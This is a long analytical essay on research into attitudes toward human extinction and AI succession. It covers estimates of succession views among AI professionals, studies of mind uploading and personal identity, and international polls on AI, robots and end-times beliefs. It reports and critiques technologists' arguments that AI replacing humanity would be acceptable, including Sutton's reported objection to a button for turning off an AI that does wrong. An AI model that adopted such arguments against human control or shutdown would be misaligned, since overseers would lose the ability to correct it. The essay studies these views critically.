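The only figures for how many AI professionals would accept human extinction seem to come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking the influence of utilitarianism at AI companies, quotes two of his estimates. He estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think humans should "just go extinct like almost all species eventually do" because AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10% are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI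 to be morally superior and the universe to be better off. The total would be between 10% and 15%, depending on how many people hold both views.

AI Frontiers cites no survey for either number. In 2024, Critch estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, seemed willing to cause human extinction in pursuit of other goals. Critch based this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had said that humanity probably did not deserve to survive. The estimate was not limited to successionists who admire AI, since people might also accept extinction because they hate humanity or care more about their own projects.

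Hundreds of frank conversations provide some evidence, especially on a subject people may avoid in public, but Critch did not choose the people at random or ask them all the same question. Because Critch works on extinction risk, colleagues with unusual opinions about extinction may be more likely to bring them up, and statements that humanity should die out are easier to remember than evasive answers. The term "AI professionals" is also vague, since it could mean the few thousand people who build the most advanced models or everyone who works with AI for a living. The top of the 2024 range was ten times the bottom, and it would be a mistake to treat the later figures as much more precise.

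### What prominent technologists have said

The most eminent researcher to defend succession is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2025. He calls succession to AI inevitable and says that we should prepare for it without fear. AI Frontiers quotes him as saying of AI causing human extinction, "I think it would be OK" if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. The condition matters, because someone could accept the statement while believing that humans make the universe better.

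Sutton was less guarded with David Price, who called such people "cheerful apocalyptics" in the Wall Street Journal. In the passages reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price then asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton began by denying that there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Sutton was rejecting one reason for objecting to extinction, but there are others, such as that killing people wrongs them.

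The views of Google co-founder Larry Page are known mainly from other people's accounts. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Page reportedly also called digital life "the natural and desirable next step". Musk later founded a rival AI company, and a remark made during an argument may not reflect Page's considered position.

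The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. Its followers think the universe tends towards greater intelligence and that people should help it along. Verdon has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not stay in living bodies. This argument differs from the impartial welfare view because an accelerationist could be satisfied with brilliant machines that felt nothing, which a utilitarian would consider worthless.

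Vox says that leading figures in technology support e/acc. It cites the investor Garry Tan, who put "e/acc" in a social media profile, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". Neither example shows a willingness to see humanity end. Many people who like the slogan may only want faster progress, and Altman's line reads like a joke.

### The "Worthy Successor" symposium

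In September 2025, a Vox reporter attended an invitation-only symposium organised by Daniel Faggella at the New York Academy of Sciences. Faggella wants people to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. He told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that AI might carry it much further than humanity and have blissful experiences we cannot imagine. On this view, it would be parochial to tie all our moral hopes to a single species.

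Over drinks, a biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, though only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI has learned from human writing and so our spirit would live on. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes speakers who make a related argument, that biological humans are too fragile to travel between the stars, so machines should carry the legacy of life on Earth.

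People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and Vox concludes that this is "not a fringe view". But attendance doesn't show agreement, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If so, the opinions in that room are a poor guide to opinions elsewhere, including at the companies whose staff attended.

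The invitations made disagreement less likely. According to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella wrote that an earlier event, in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, focused on "posthuman transition". People who dislike that idea would mostly stay away. Reporters then talk to some of those who attend, and the most startling remarks are the most likely to be published.

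Before a public event at Harvard University, attendees put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the average among Grace's researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and also to changes in the question and the two years between the surveys.

### Whether many more agree in private

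AI Frontiers argues that accelerationist views are more common inside the AI industry than outside it, and that people in the industry keep quiet about them. Its main example is Michael Druggan, who expressed such views online while working at xAI and then announced that the job had ended because of posts about "my stance on AI philosophy". Others at the company could reasonably conclude that it was safer to keep quiet. A Vox reporter covering an event also had to agree to name only the keynote speakers, which suggests that some guests feared being identified.

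Sutton, Verdon and Faggella all speak openly about their views, and Sutton explained his to a national newspaper. Landymore's headline, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, nonetheless describes such hopes as secret. Being at peace with an outcome is also different from hoping for it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* mentions a 2015 attempt to found a religion, Way of the Future, devoted to worshipping a godhead based on AI. Its founders were open about their enthusiasm, but people can worship an AI without wanting humans to disappear.

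Social pressure may also lead people to sound more relaxed about the end of humanity than they are. Summarising a podcast interview, Qureshi reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley and that boldly disruptive projects earn admiration.

Anonymous surveys reduce both pressures. Dreksler's team asked researchers whether society should protect human welfare for its own sake. Of the 520 who answered, four disagreed and eight were neutral. If a tenth of the field privately despised humanity, more than four would probably have disagreed. The result is weaker evidence about people who like humans but expect AI to be better.

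The essay makes a different case against utilitarians, because it accepts that they can discuss their views openly. It notes that several senior people at AI companies have ties to effective altruism, including through marriage and a shared house. These ties do not show what anyone thinks about replacement, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction. But it argues that they might accept some risk of extinction for the sake of a vast number of happy AIs. In Schubert's study, most of the effective altruists who prioritised existential risk found extinction uniquely bad, but none of the outcomes included an AI successor, so the result does not show whether they would accept that risk.

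The essay also cites Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they would be more likely to answer moral questions correctly. That would be succession, but not necessarily extinction. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which extremely happy AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. The essay compares the human share to a terrarium, but 0.01% of a galaxy of 100 billion stars would be ten million stars, so humans could be far richer than we are now, even if they no longer ruled.

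### How far technologists differ from the public

AI researchers are more optimistic about the technology than the public. In the UCL survey, 87% thought its benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57% in an official survey of the British public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those based in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest.

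AI researchers are optimistic about AI, but they also see dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. In the UCL survey, researchers and the public both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms. In the same survey, 29% of the researchers wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, while four in ten did not, according to Tech Brew.

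None of this shows that technologists are more willing than the public to be replaced, even if Critch's estimates are right. About 7% of Coleman's American participants said that human extinction would be good, and roughly another quarter said it would be neither good nor bad. Critch's estimates of 5% and 10% are close to that 7%, although the questions differ and presumably few members of the public had AI successors in mind. Technologists may differ from the public more in why they hold such views than in how many of them do.

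AI researchers and technologists have unusual influence because few people have the skills to build the most advanced AI. A belief held by 5% of them could matter more than one held by 5% of voters, especially if the head of an AI company shares it.

To compare the two groups properly, researchers would have to ask both the same question about a peaceful succession in an anonymous survey. If 10% of 1,000 randomly chosen AI professionals gave a particular answer, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, provided that most of those invited replied. Response rates of 6% to 8% make estimates much less certain.

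Some people might hide their opinion even then. Pollsters sometimes address this with a list experiment. Half the participants read four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half do the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as "It would be fine for AI to replace humanity." If the average counts are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10% agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has had to reveal whether they do. But the method needs very large samples. If the counts had a standard deviation of 1, even 4,260 participants, as many as in the UCL survey, would leave a margin of error of about six points, too wide to tell 5% from 10%.

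## Vignette studies of mind uploading and human enhancement

At Faggella's symposium, one biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI instead of giving way to it. Other people look forward to mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer and running it there. If everybody did this, no biological humans would be left, but it isn't obvious that humanity would have died out. Someone who thinks an uploaded person is still the same person, and still human, could see that future as survival, while someone who disagrees would see it as extinction, even though machines would still hold dead people's memories.

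Psychologists have studied whether people approve of mind uploading, which changes seem to turn someone into a different person, and what people think of enhanced humans. Nearly all of these experiments are about one individual, so applying their results to a species requires a further inference.

### A scientist who moves into a computer

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his own brain. The machines replace his neurons one at a time, copy each neuron's work to a computer, and then shut down. His body goes limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal."

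In one study, 160 visitors to a Finnish public library read one of four versions of a story in which a mind was transferred into a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Approval did not differ significantly between the versions, and the researchers concluded that people object to the transfer itself and not to its destination. But with only about 40 people per version, a comparison between two versions would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about four times in ten, so the destination could still matter a good deal.

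Another 221 library visitors read one of two versions of the story, in which the scientist's heart either stopped or kept beating after his brain activity ceased. Some also read how he felt afterwards, but neither detail had a detectable effect.

Participants' own attitudes were better predictors. People condemned uploading more if they cared about moral purity, which includes valuing chastity, or were easily disgusted by sexual matters. Science fiction fans were more approving. Among 303 Finnish students, each extra point on a seven-point measure of interest in science fiction went with 0.21 points more approval when students were otherwise similar. Approval fell by 0.14 points for each extra point on purity and by 0.17 for each extra point on sexual disgust. Stories may have made the idea seem normal to fans, or people who already like such ideas may seek out the stories.

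Few participants seem to have found the scientist's behaviour revolting, since average ratings of how disgusting or dirty it was fell between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7. Sensitivity to germs didn't predict condemnation. Laakasuo said in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* that the team kept finding the link with sexual disgust but could not explain it.

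Laakasuo and colleagues also suggest that people see uploading as a way to extend life rather than as a kind of death. The evidence for this is weak. People who feared death approved of uploading slightly more, but the link was no longer statistically significant in the final analysis, which took sexual disgust into account. The researchers also report that people who condemned suicide approved of uploading more. However, they say that higher scores on their suicide scale meant more acceptance of suicide, and people with higher scores approved of uploading more. If that description of the scale is correct, the result is the opposite of what they report.

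Participants didn't have to decide whether the scientist had survived, because the story said that he woke up. Many people doubted that computers can feel when asked about digital humans, and someone with that doubt might think that nobody woke up.

### Approval and dark personality traits

*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), a later study of 1,007 native English speakers, tested for links between approval of uploading and the "dark" traits that Schönegger measured in research on antinatalism. Some AI safety researchers had warned that uploading might appeal most to callous people, who could use it to gain power over others.

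| Measure | Correlation with approval of uploading |
|---|---|
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 |
| Willingness to harm one person to save others | 0.26 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 |

The researchers preregistered their prediction of a link with psychopathy. The link was weak and depended on how they analysed the data, so they tried Machiavellianism instead and found a more robust link. The abstract presents the Machiavellianism result as preregistered, but the article describes that analysis as exploratory.

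A correlation of 0.18 is small. If we divided the participants into two equal halves by how Machiavellian they were, about 56% of the more Machiavellian half and 44% of the less Machiavellian half would approve more than the typical participant. The participants were also judging someone else's decision, and people can approve of a decision without wanting to make it themselves.

Another explanation is that Machiavellian people may mind rule-breaking less. In the story, a scientist named Henry experiments on himself because getting the permits would take too long. Participants then judged whether the law should forbid what he did and whether he should be punished. Researchers could test this explanation with a version of the story in which Henry has the permits.

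The second row of the table covers what the article calls utilitarianism, measured with dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers. People who would push the stranger don't necessarily care about everyone's welfare equally, so the correlation of 0.26 doesn't show that supporters of the impartial welfare view favour uploading.

*Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) asked 128 people what they would want for themselves. Participants spent an average of 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, using clips from a television comedy and a video game. Just over half would want a physical body after uploading, and many others said it depended on the body. Living as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option, and a robot body didn't appeal to most people either. Participants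 therefore cared about the destination of the upload, which had made no detectable difference when Finnish library visitors judged a stranger's choice.

### What makes someone a different person

Many philosophers have emphasised memory in explaining what makes someone the same person over time. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) tested whether ordinary people do too. They told 148 Americans about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Participants rated how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim.

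| Effect of the operation on Jim | Average rating (1 = still Jim, 7 = not Jim) |
|---|---|
| No mental change | 2.3 |
| Can't recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Has no desires | 3.7 |
| Has lost memories of his own life | 3.7 |
| Has lost his moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of his conscience moved the average past the midpoint of 4. In another study, 209 people rated how much a pill that removed a single trait would change someone. On average, they thought losing empathy for the suffering of others would change a person by 64%, and forgetting how to ride a bike by 20%. But some non-moral losses mattered just as much, including traumatic memories (66%) and the ability to recognise loved ones (69%). Strohminger and Nichols think memory matters mainly because it connects us to other people. According to *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, Feldman and Wong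 successfully repeated the research in 2025.

Whether someone changes for the better or the worse also affects how much people see them as the same person. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) adapted the story of a railway worker whose character reportedly worsened after an iron rod went through his brain. Some of the 140 participants read about a kind man who became cruel, and the others read about a cruel man who became kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), the average rating was 3.26 for the man who became cruel and 2.61 for the man who became kind. This difference was fairly small, at 0.36 standard deviations. A second experiment, about a Russian nobleman who gains or loses his socialist ideals, produced a similar difference of 0.40 standard deviations.

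Tobia considers several explanations. We may feel that someone who improves is finally showing their good side. Saying "he's a different person" about someone who has gotten worse may be an exaggeration, like saying "I'm not myself today". Or getting worse may really threaten a person's identity more than getting better does.

Even the man who became cruel stayed on the "same person" side of Tobia's scale, while Jim without a conscience did not. This is probably partly because Tobia spelled out that "a different person" meant the original man no longer existed, whereas Strohminger and Nichols asked only whether the patient was "still Jim". "The same person" can mean someone who is alike or someone who is literally the same individual. Identical twins, for example, are the same only in the first sense. *One—But Not the Same* discusses this ambiguity, which affects much of the research. The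 psychologists Starmans and Bloom argue that participants who say Jim has become someone else mean only that he is very unlike his old self, so he would still owe his old debts.

### Whether people act on these judgments

In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) tried to answer this criticism by asking 290 Americans what they would owe the changed person. Participants thought of someone close to them and imagined a mad scientist swapping that person's brain with a stranger's. They then said which of the two patients was the person they loved. When nothing else had changed, 76% chose the patient with their loved one's brain, compared with 63% when both patients had lost their memories and 51% when both had lost their consciences. With fewer than 100 people in each group on average, the gap between 63% and 51% could be due to chance. But participants also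 rated how far the patient with their loved one's brain was still their loved one, and those ratings fell clearly only when the patients had lost their consciences.

Participants then read that there was only enough medicine for one patient. Most still chose the patient with their loved one's brain, but more refused to save either patient when both had lost their consciences. Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that participants were thinking about identity and not just similarity. However, some may have refused because both patients had become dangerous, regardless of who they were.

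UC Santa Barbara's *When brain leaves body does identity move?* describes a study by Protzko and colleagues in which lawyers, accountants and bankers were even more likely than other people to say that an obligation stays with the body that incurred it rather than following the brain. An upload leaves both behind, so on that view it might not owe the original person's debts.

*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports new tests of cases in which someone's mind moves to a new body, or someone's body survives without their memories and character. The results suggest that most people think it takes very little for a person to survive. If so, many would probably accept an imperfect upload as the original person, provided they believed it had experiences.

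### One person in two places

A computer could run several copies of the same mind. The neuron-by-neuron story in the two uploading studies avoids this problem because the original stops working as the upload starts. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri found that most of their participants accepted that one person can be in two places at once, though many philosophers have assumed that nobody thinks this.

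In their first experiment, 100 Americans read about Derek, who steps into a teleporter on Earth. In one version, a figure steps out on Venus and hugs his wife, and 86% said that this was Derek and that someone else had hugged his mother. In the other version, a second figure steps out on Mars and hugs his mother, and 70% said that Derek had hugged both women. When the researchers asked where Derek was, only 56% ticked both planets, so some participants may not have fully accepted what their first answer implied. But 73% gave the equivalent answer about a story in which surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies. In further experiments, people still tended to say there was one Derek after the two had lived apart for a week.

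Someone who thinks this way doesn't need to worry that a copy would survive while the original died. But if a thousand copies of one scientist are all the same person, a computer running them would contain only one member of humanity. People who count the copies as a thousand different people may also wonder whether humanity has survived if everyone in the population had the same childhood.

### An upload that remembers everything but feels less

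Suppose a woman uploads her mind, and the upload remembers her whole life and is as clever as she was, but no longer feels any warmth towards her children. None of these experiments tested this case, but together they suggest how people might judge it.

The move itself would probably not stop most people from seeing the upload as the same woman. Most participants accepted that Derek had reached Venus, even though his body on Earth had disappeared. But a living man stepped out of the teleporter, and people might be less willing to accept a computer program as the same person.

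The upload's memories would make people more likely to see her as the same person, and her loss of warmth would make them less likely to. The closest comparison is with the brain transplant patients who kept their memories but lost their consciences, whom about half of the participants still recognised as their loved one. Those patients no longer knew right from wrong, whereas the upload might behave decently, but they still had the original brain.

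How people describe the change would matter too. Her children would see a loss, but an engineer might say the upload had become calmer and fairer. If Tobia's results apply here, the engineer would be more willing than the children to call the upload the same woman. A second upload that kept her warmth might make the cold one seem even less like her. Tobia mentions an episode of *Star Trek* in which a fault splits Captain Kirk into a good man and an evil one. The crew call the good one captain and the evil one an impostor.

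Together, these results suggest that perhaps half of people would say the cold upload was still the woman, and many of them would add that she had lost something essential. Asking the upload whether it was still her wouldn't settle the question. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them, and asked whether an upload would count as a genuine revival. One respondent pointed out that a faithful copy of someone enthusiastic about uploading would be enthusiastic too. The copy's enthusiasm therefore wouldn't show whether the original person had survived.

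The people most willing to upload might also be less troubled by a loss of warmth. *The dark path to eternal life* found that people who scored higher for psychopathy approved of uploading slightly more, and *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that such people give moral traits less weight when judging identity. But the correlation between psychopathy and approval was 0.15, which is too small to tell us much about any particular person who volunteers to upload.

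### Enhanced people

Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) found that people tend to see those who have enhanced their mental abilities as less human, which is a separate judgment from whether they are still the same person. Psychologists use "less human" for someone who seems cold or machine-like, so the finding doesn't show that people think an enhanced person no longer belongs to the human species. A participant might call a colleague with a brain implant robotic and still consider that colleague a human being.

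Thornton and colleagues describe a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which about two thirds of a representative sample of Americans were worried about brain chips that would improve healthy people's concentration and ability to process information. About the same share would not want one. Some participants feared that the chips would create "superhumans". The figures are ten years old, and both the technology and public opinion may have changed since then.

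Sattler and Pietralla (2022) found that people were more willing to accept brain technology that restores a normal ability than technology that raises an ability above the normal level. Arras and Cerqui (2005) asked more than 2,000 visitors to a robotics exhibition about having a mobile phone implanted in their brain. Most disliked the idea, but visitors under 18 were more accepting.

Most participants in the AIMS survey supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans. They might worry about changes to human nature, hackers, or a widening gap between rich and poor. If everyone could have the enhancement, people who object only because of the gap should stop objecting, while those who want humanity to stay as it is might object even more.

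### From a person to a species

A species can survive after all its current members have died. Humanity has outlived everyone born before 1850, even though their descendants are different people. Enhanced descendants, such as people whose parents had edited their genes, likewise would not need the memories of earlier people to count as a continuation of humanity.

People may still judge the two cases similarly. If moral character seems central to who a person is, it may also seem central to what humanity is. People might then see kind and generous posthumans as a more mature humanity, and cruel or indifferent ones as the end of humanity, even if they had human bodies and remembered our history. This is only a guess, since Tobia's experiments were about individuals, but researchers could test it by describing the same descendants to everyone and changing only whether they had become kinder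 or colder than we are.

Whether people approve of one person uploading is a poor guide to whether they would approve of everyone doing it. A participant who sees nothing wrong with one scientist moving into a computer may be assuming that billions of other people will stay as they are, and could be horrified if everyone uploaded and no more children were born. Others might forbid a risky experiment on one man but welcome uploading once it was safe and everyone could choose it.

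These judgments could also change how people answer Coleman's question about extinction, which concerned human beings. Respondents who think uploads are only copies would count a world populated only by uploads as extinction, but those who think uploads are human beings would not. An AI built from scratch has nobody's memories, so its supporters would have to defend it as a successor to humanity on other grounds, perhaps as humanity's child.

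In the video game that Thornton and colleagues used, a meteor has devastated the Earth and the hero tries to launch a box of scanned human minds into space. They describe this as "ensuring humanity continues". A survey could ask whether people agree with that description, and then change the story so that the box contains minds that were never human.

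## Comparisons across countries, religions and political groups

Most participants in the studies so far were American, so researchers know much less about how views of extinction and AI differ between countries. Most comparisons between groups measure how worried people are, which depends on what they expect to happen as well as on what they value.

### What a difference between groups can mean

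Suppose people's concern about a danger equals how likely they think it is multiplied by how bad they think it would be. Someone who gives an outcome a 2% chance and rates its badness at 100 would be as concerned as someone who gives it a 10% chance and rates its badness at 20. If a poll measured only concern, their answers would be the same, although the first person thinks the outcome would be five times as bad. Support for action also depends on whether people think anything would help.

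Coleman and colleagues compared how likely and how bad American and Chinese participants thought extinction would be, but the two samples came from different panels, seven months apart. The Americans estimated the chance of extinction in the next 100 years, while the Chinese participants estimated it for "this century", which had only 78 years left. A professional translated the questions and a native speaker checked them, but even an accurate translation can make an event sound more remote or more frightening. The researchers had expected lower estimates in China because collectivist societies may worry less about technology and feel more optimistic about the future, but the results did not support this prediction. To keep the study low-risk for Chinese participants, they didn't ask them about political affiliation, so they could not compare political groups in China.

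People in different countries also use rating scales differently. In some countries they tend to choose the middle, and in others they tend to choose the ends or agree with whatever they read. If people in two countries think extinction is equally bad, but those in one country answer 5 or 6 where those in the other answer 7, the averages will differ by more than a point.

Even a perfect comparison of two countries can't show which of the many differences between them affects people's views. Researchers would need dozens of countries, and nobody seems to have asked people in that many whether extinction would be bad or whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace us. Studies that compare values across countries usually cover only two. One found that adults in the United States and Spain favoured a person over an equally smart monkey to almost the same degree.

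### Enthusiasm for AI around the world

Polls about AI in general cover far more countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports the fifth year of a survey in 32 countries. On average, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about products and services that use AI and to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Across all the countries, about as many people said AI made them excited as nervous, and many said both. Attitudes have changed little since 2023, although the technology has changed a great deal.

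Other polls show a similar regional pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) brings together several international surveys and finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and are also the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. Some of their optimism may therefore come from confidence in government rather than from their view of machines.

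Polls by Pew Research Center and Ipsos disagree about whether people worldwide like AI. In Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries, more people were concerned than excited. The two organisations surveyed different countries and asked different questions. Pew asks which feeling is stronger or whether the two are equal, whereas Ipsos lets people report both. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot but worries more about losing their job would count as excited and nervous for Ipsos, but only as concerned for Pew.

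Online surveys can also exaggerate the difference between rich and poor countries. Where fewer people use the internet, those who answer tend to be richer and better educated than the rest of the population. In the Ipsos survey, 70% of high-income workers said AI had saved them time in the past year, compared with 54% of low-income workers. If the sample in a poorer country contains too many high earners, the country will look keener on AI than it is.

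These polls are mostly about AI as a product. A person in Jakarta's excitement about AI services doesn't show whether they think AI should replace humans.

### Robots in Japan and the United States

Writers on robotics have often claimed that East Asians accept machines as moral beings more readily than Westerners do, and that religion is the reason. In the Bible and the Qur'an, God places humans above other creatures. Shinto, the traditional religion of Japan, treats people as part of nature. Scholars often call it animistic, meaning that it sees life or a soul in everything, so on this account a robot could have a soul too.

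The regional polls don't fit this explanation well. Southeast Asia and Latin America are both more enthusiastic about AI than Europe is, yet most people in Latin America are Christian, and Southeast Asia includes Indonesia and Malaysia, where most people are Muslim. But people can be enthusiastic about AI as a product without feeling moral concern for it, so moral concern needs to be tested separately.

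*Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots and read 13 short stories in which someone hurts or insults a robot, for example by repeatedly firing a pellet gun at one in the woods. They rated each act from completely acceptable to completely unacceptable.

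The Japanese participants objected more, by 0.54 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each country at random, the Japanese person would object more about 65% of the time. This supports the first half of the claim, that people in Japan show more moral concern for robots.

The evidence for the second half, about religion, is much weaker. The two countries had almost the same animism scores, but the Japanese participants should have scored higher if animism explained the difference. The questions covered habits, such as feeling that a handmade object takes on part of its maker's soul, and beliefs, such as the idea that the ocean is conscious.

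The equal animism scores could hide a real difference between the Japanese and American participants, for two reasons. The researchers left out a set of questions about divinity in nature because it was too closely tied to Shinto, so they may have removed the kind of animism that is more common in Japan. The Japanese participants may also have been more reluctant to agree with strong statements. They scored about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the Americans on empathic concern, and it's hard to believe that Japanese people care that much less about others. They may have understated their animism in the same way.

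The researchers also estimated how differences within each country were related to concern for robots. The table shows the change in concern, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

| Measure | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Animism | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | −0.06 |

Anthropocentrism is the belief that humans are the centre of the world and that everything else exists for their good. (The article prints the Japanese figure as 0.06 but calls the effect negative, and its other results suggest that a minus sign is missing.)

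In the United States, religious people cared slightly less about robots than nonreligious people did, while in Japan they cared slightly more. In each country, religious belief accounted for less than 1% of the differences between individuals. Religious people in both countries tended to be more anthropocentric and more animistic. The link with anthropocentrism was stronger in the United States and the link with animism was much stronger in Japan, which may be why religious belief had opposite effects. Once the researchers took these values into account, religious belief made no significant difference in either country.

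"Religious" may not mean the same thing in the two countries. Religious belief and visits to temples, shrines or churches were moderately correlated among the Americans (0.43) but only weakly among the Japanese (0.15). Many people in Japan visit shrines out of custom, for sightseeing or to pray for their families, so researchers who used attendance to identify believers would often be wrong there.

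Ikari and colleagues' figures suggest that anthropocentrism explains only a small part of the difference between the countries, although they call it the main driver. The Americans scored about 0.34 standard deviations higher on anthropocentrism. Even using the effect found among Americans, the larger of the two, this gap predicts a difference in concern of about 0.07 (0.34 × 0.22), roughly a seventh of the 0.54 they found.

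The rest could have many other causes. Some scholars argue that the idea of Japan as a "robot nation" comes partly from government policy and publicity. Japan's ageing population may make people see robots as future carers. China, Japan and South Korea are also among the world's largest buyers of industrial robots. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to explain it, since the two samples reported about the same exposure to robots and to stories about them. The Japanese participants may also disapprove more of cruelty or vandalism whoever the victim is. This can't be ruled out, because the survey had no stories with human victims.

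Other studies have found little sign of a sharp divide between East and West. American studies had found that when saving several lives requires sacrificing one, people blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports two experiments that found parallel judgments in Japan. Holding a robot responsible for its decisions is different from caring about its welfare, so both results could be right.

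Neuroscience News' *Robo-Religion* describes studies of robot preachers, mostly in Eastern religions. People rated the robots' credibility at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.51 for human preachers, and those who heard a robot's sermon were less willing to share its message or hand out flyers for the temple. Without the same test in a church, we can't tell whether Christians would be more sceptical of robot preachers than worshippers in these traditions.

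Someone can think it cruel to shoot at a robot and still be horrified at robots replacing humanity. The closest evidence on East Asian views about the end of humanity comes from Coleman's small Chinese sample, in which about as many people called extinction bad as in the American samples.

### Who expects the end of the world

Religion is more obviously connected to extinction, through prophecies about how the world will end. The best figures come from Pew Research Center's 2022 survey of end-times beliefs among 10,156 Americans, which used a random sample, unlike most studies of extinction. The table compares two of its questions.

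| Group | We are living in the end times | Jesus will definitely or probably return in my lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Protestants in historically Black churches | 76% | 22% |
| Evangelical Protestants | 63% | 21% |
| Catholics | 27% | 7% |
| All adults | 39% | 10% |

At least two thirds of the evangelicals who said we are living in the end times did not say that Jesus would probably return in their lifetime. Many of them may think of the end times as a period that has already lasted for generations and could last for many more. Among people with no religion, 23% also said we are living in the end times.

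Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say we are living in the end times. But party alone doesn't explain the belief, because Black Americans, most of whom vote Democratic, were among the groups most likely to hold it (68%, compared with 34% of White Americans).

Some people who say the world will end soon may not fully believe it. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have made sure to visit their relatives or taken out large loans they never expected to repay. Looking for such actions is a reasonable way to test belief in a prophecy with a date, but it works less well for people who think the end could come at any time in the next 50 years, because they still have to plan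 for tomorrow.

### How beliefs about the end affect the response to danger

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White, Shariff and Norenzayan tried to explain why two people who both expect the end of the world may respond to the same danger in opposite ways. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 participants, then gave it to 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. It measures how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much control they feel they have, and whether they think the end will be good or bad.

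Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, such as environmental disasters, nuclear war or unregulated AI. They rated how severe it was and how much of its harm they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. According to Petrova, the different beliefs predicted different answers.

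People who expected the world to end soon thought the risks were more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. We would expect this if they thought a nuclear crisis or a pandemic could itself be the end.

People who thought humans would cause the end also took the risks more seriously. UBC Psychology reports that they too supported more extreme action, since humans can often prevent what they cause.

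People who thought God would bring about the end were less willing to support such measures. If God has already decided the outcome, laws and spending can't change it, and trying to might seem disobedient. These people could value humanity as much as anyone and still see no point in spending money to protect it.

Many people hold both beliefs. UBC Psychology quotes Billet as saying that religious and nonreligious participants alike thought humans play an important role in the fate of the species. An evangelical might believe that human wickedness will bring on a disaster God has foretold, and the two beliefs would push that person's answers in opposite directions.

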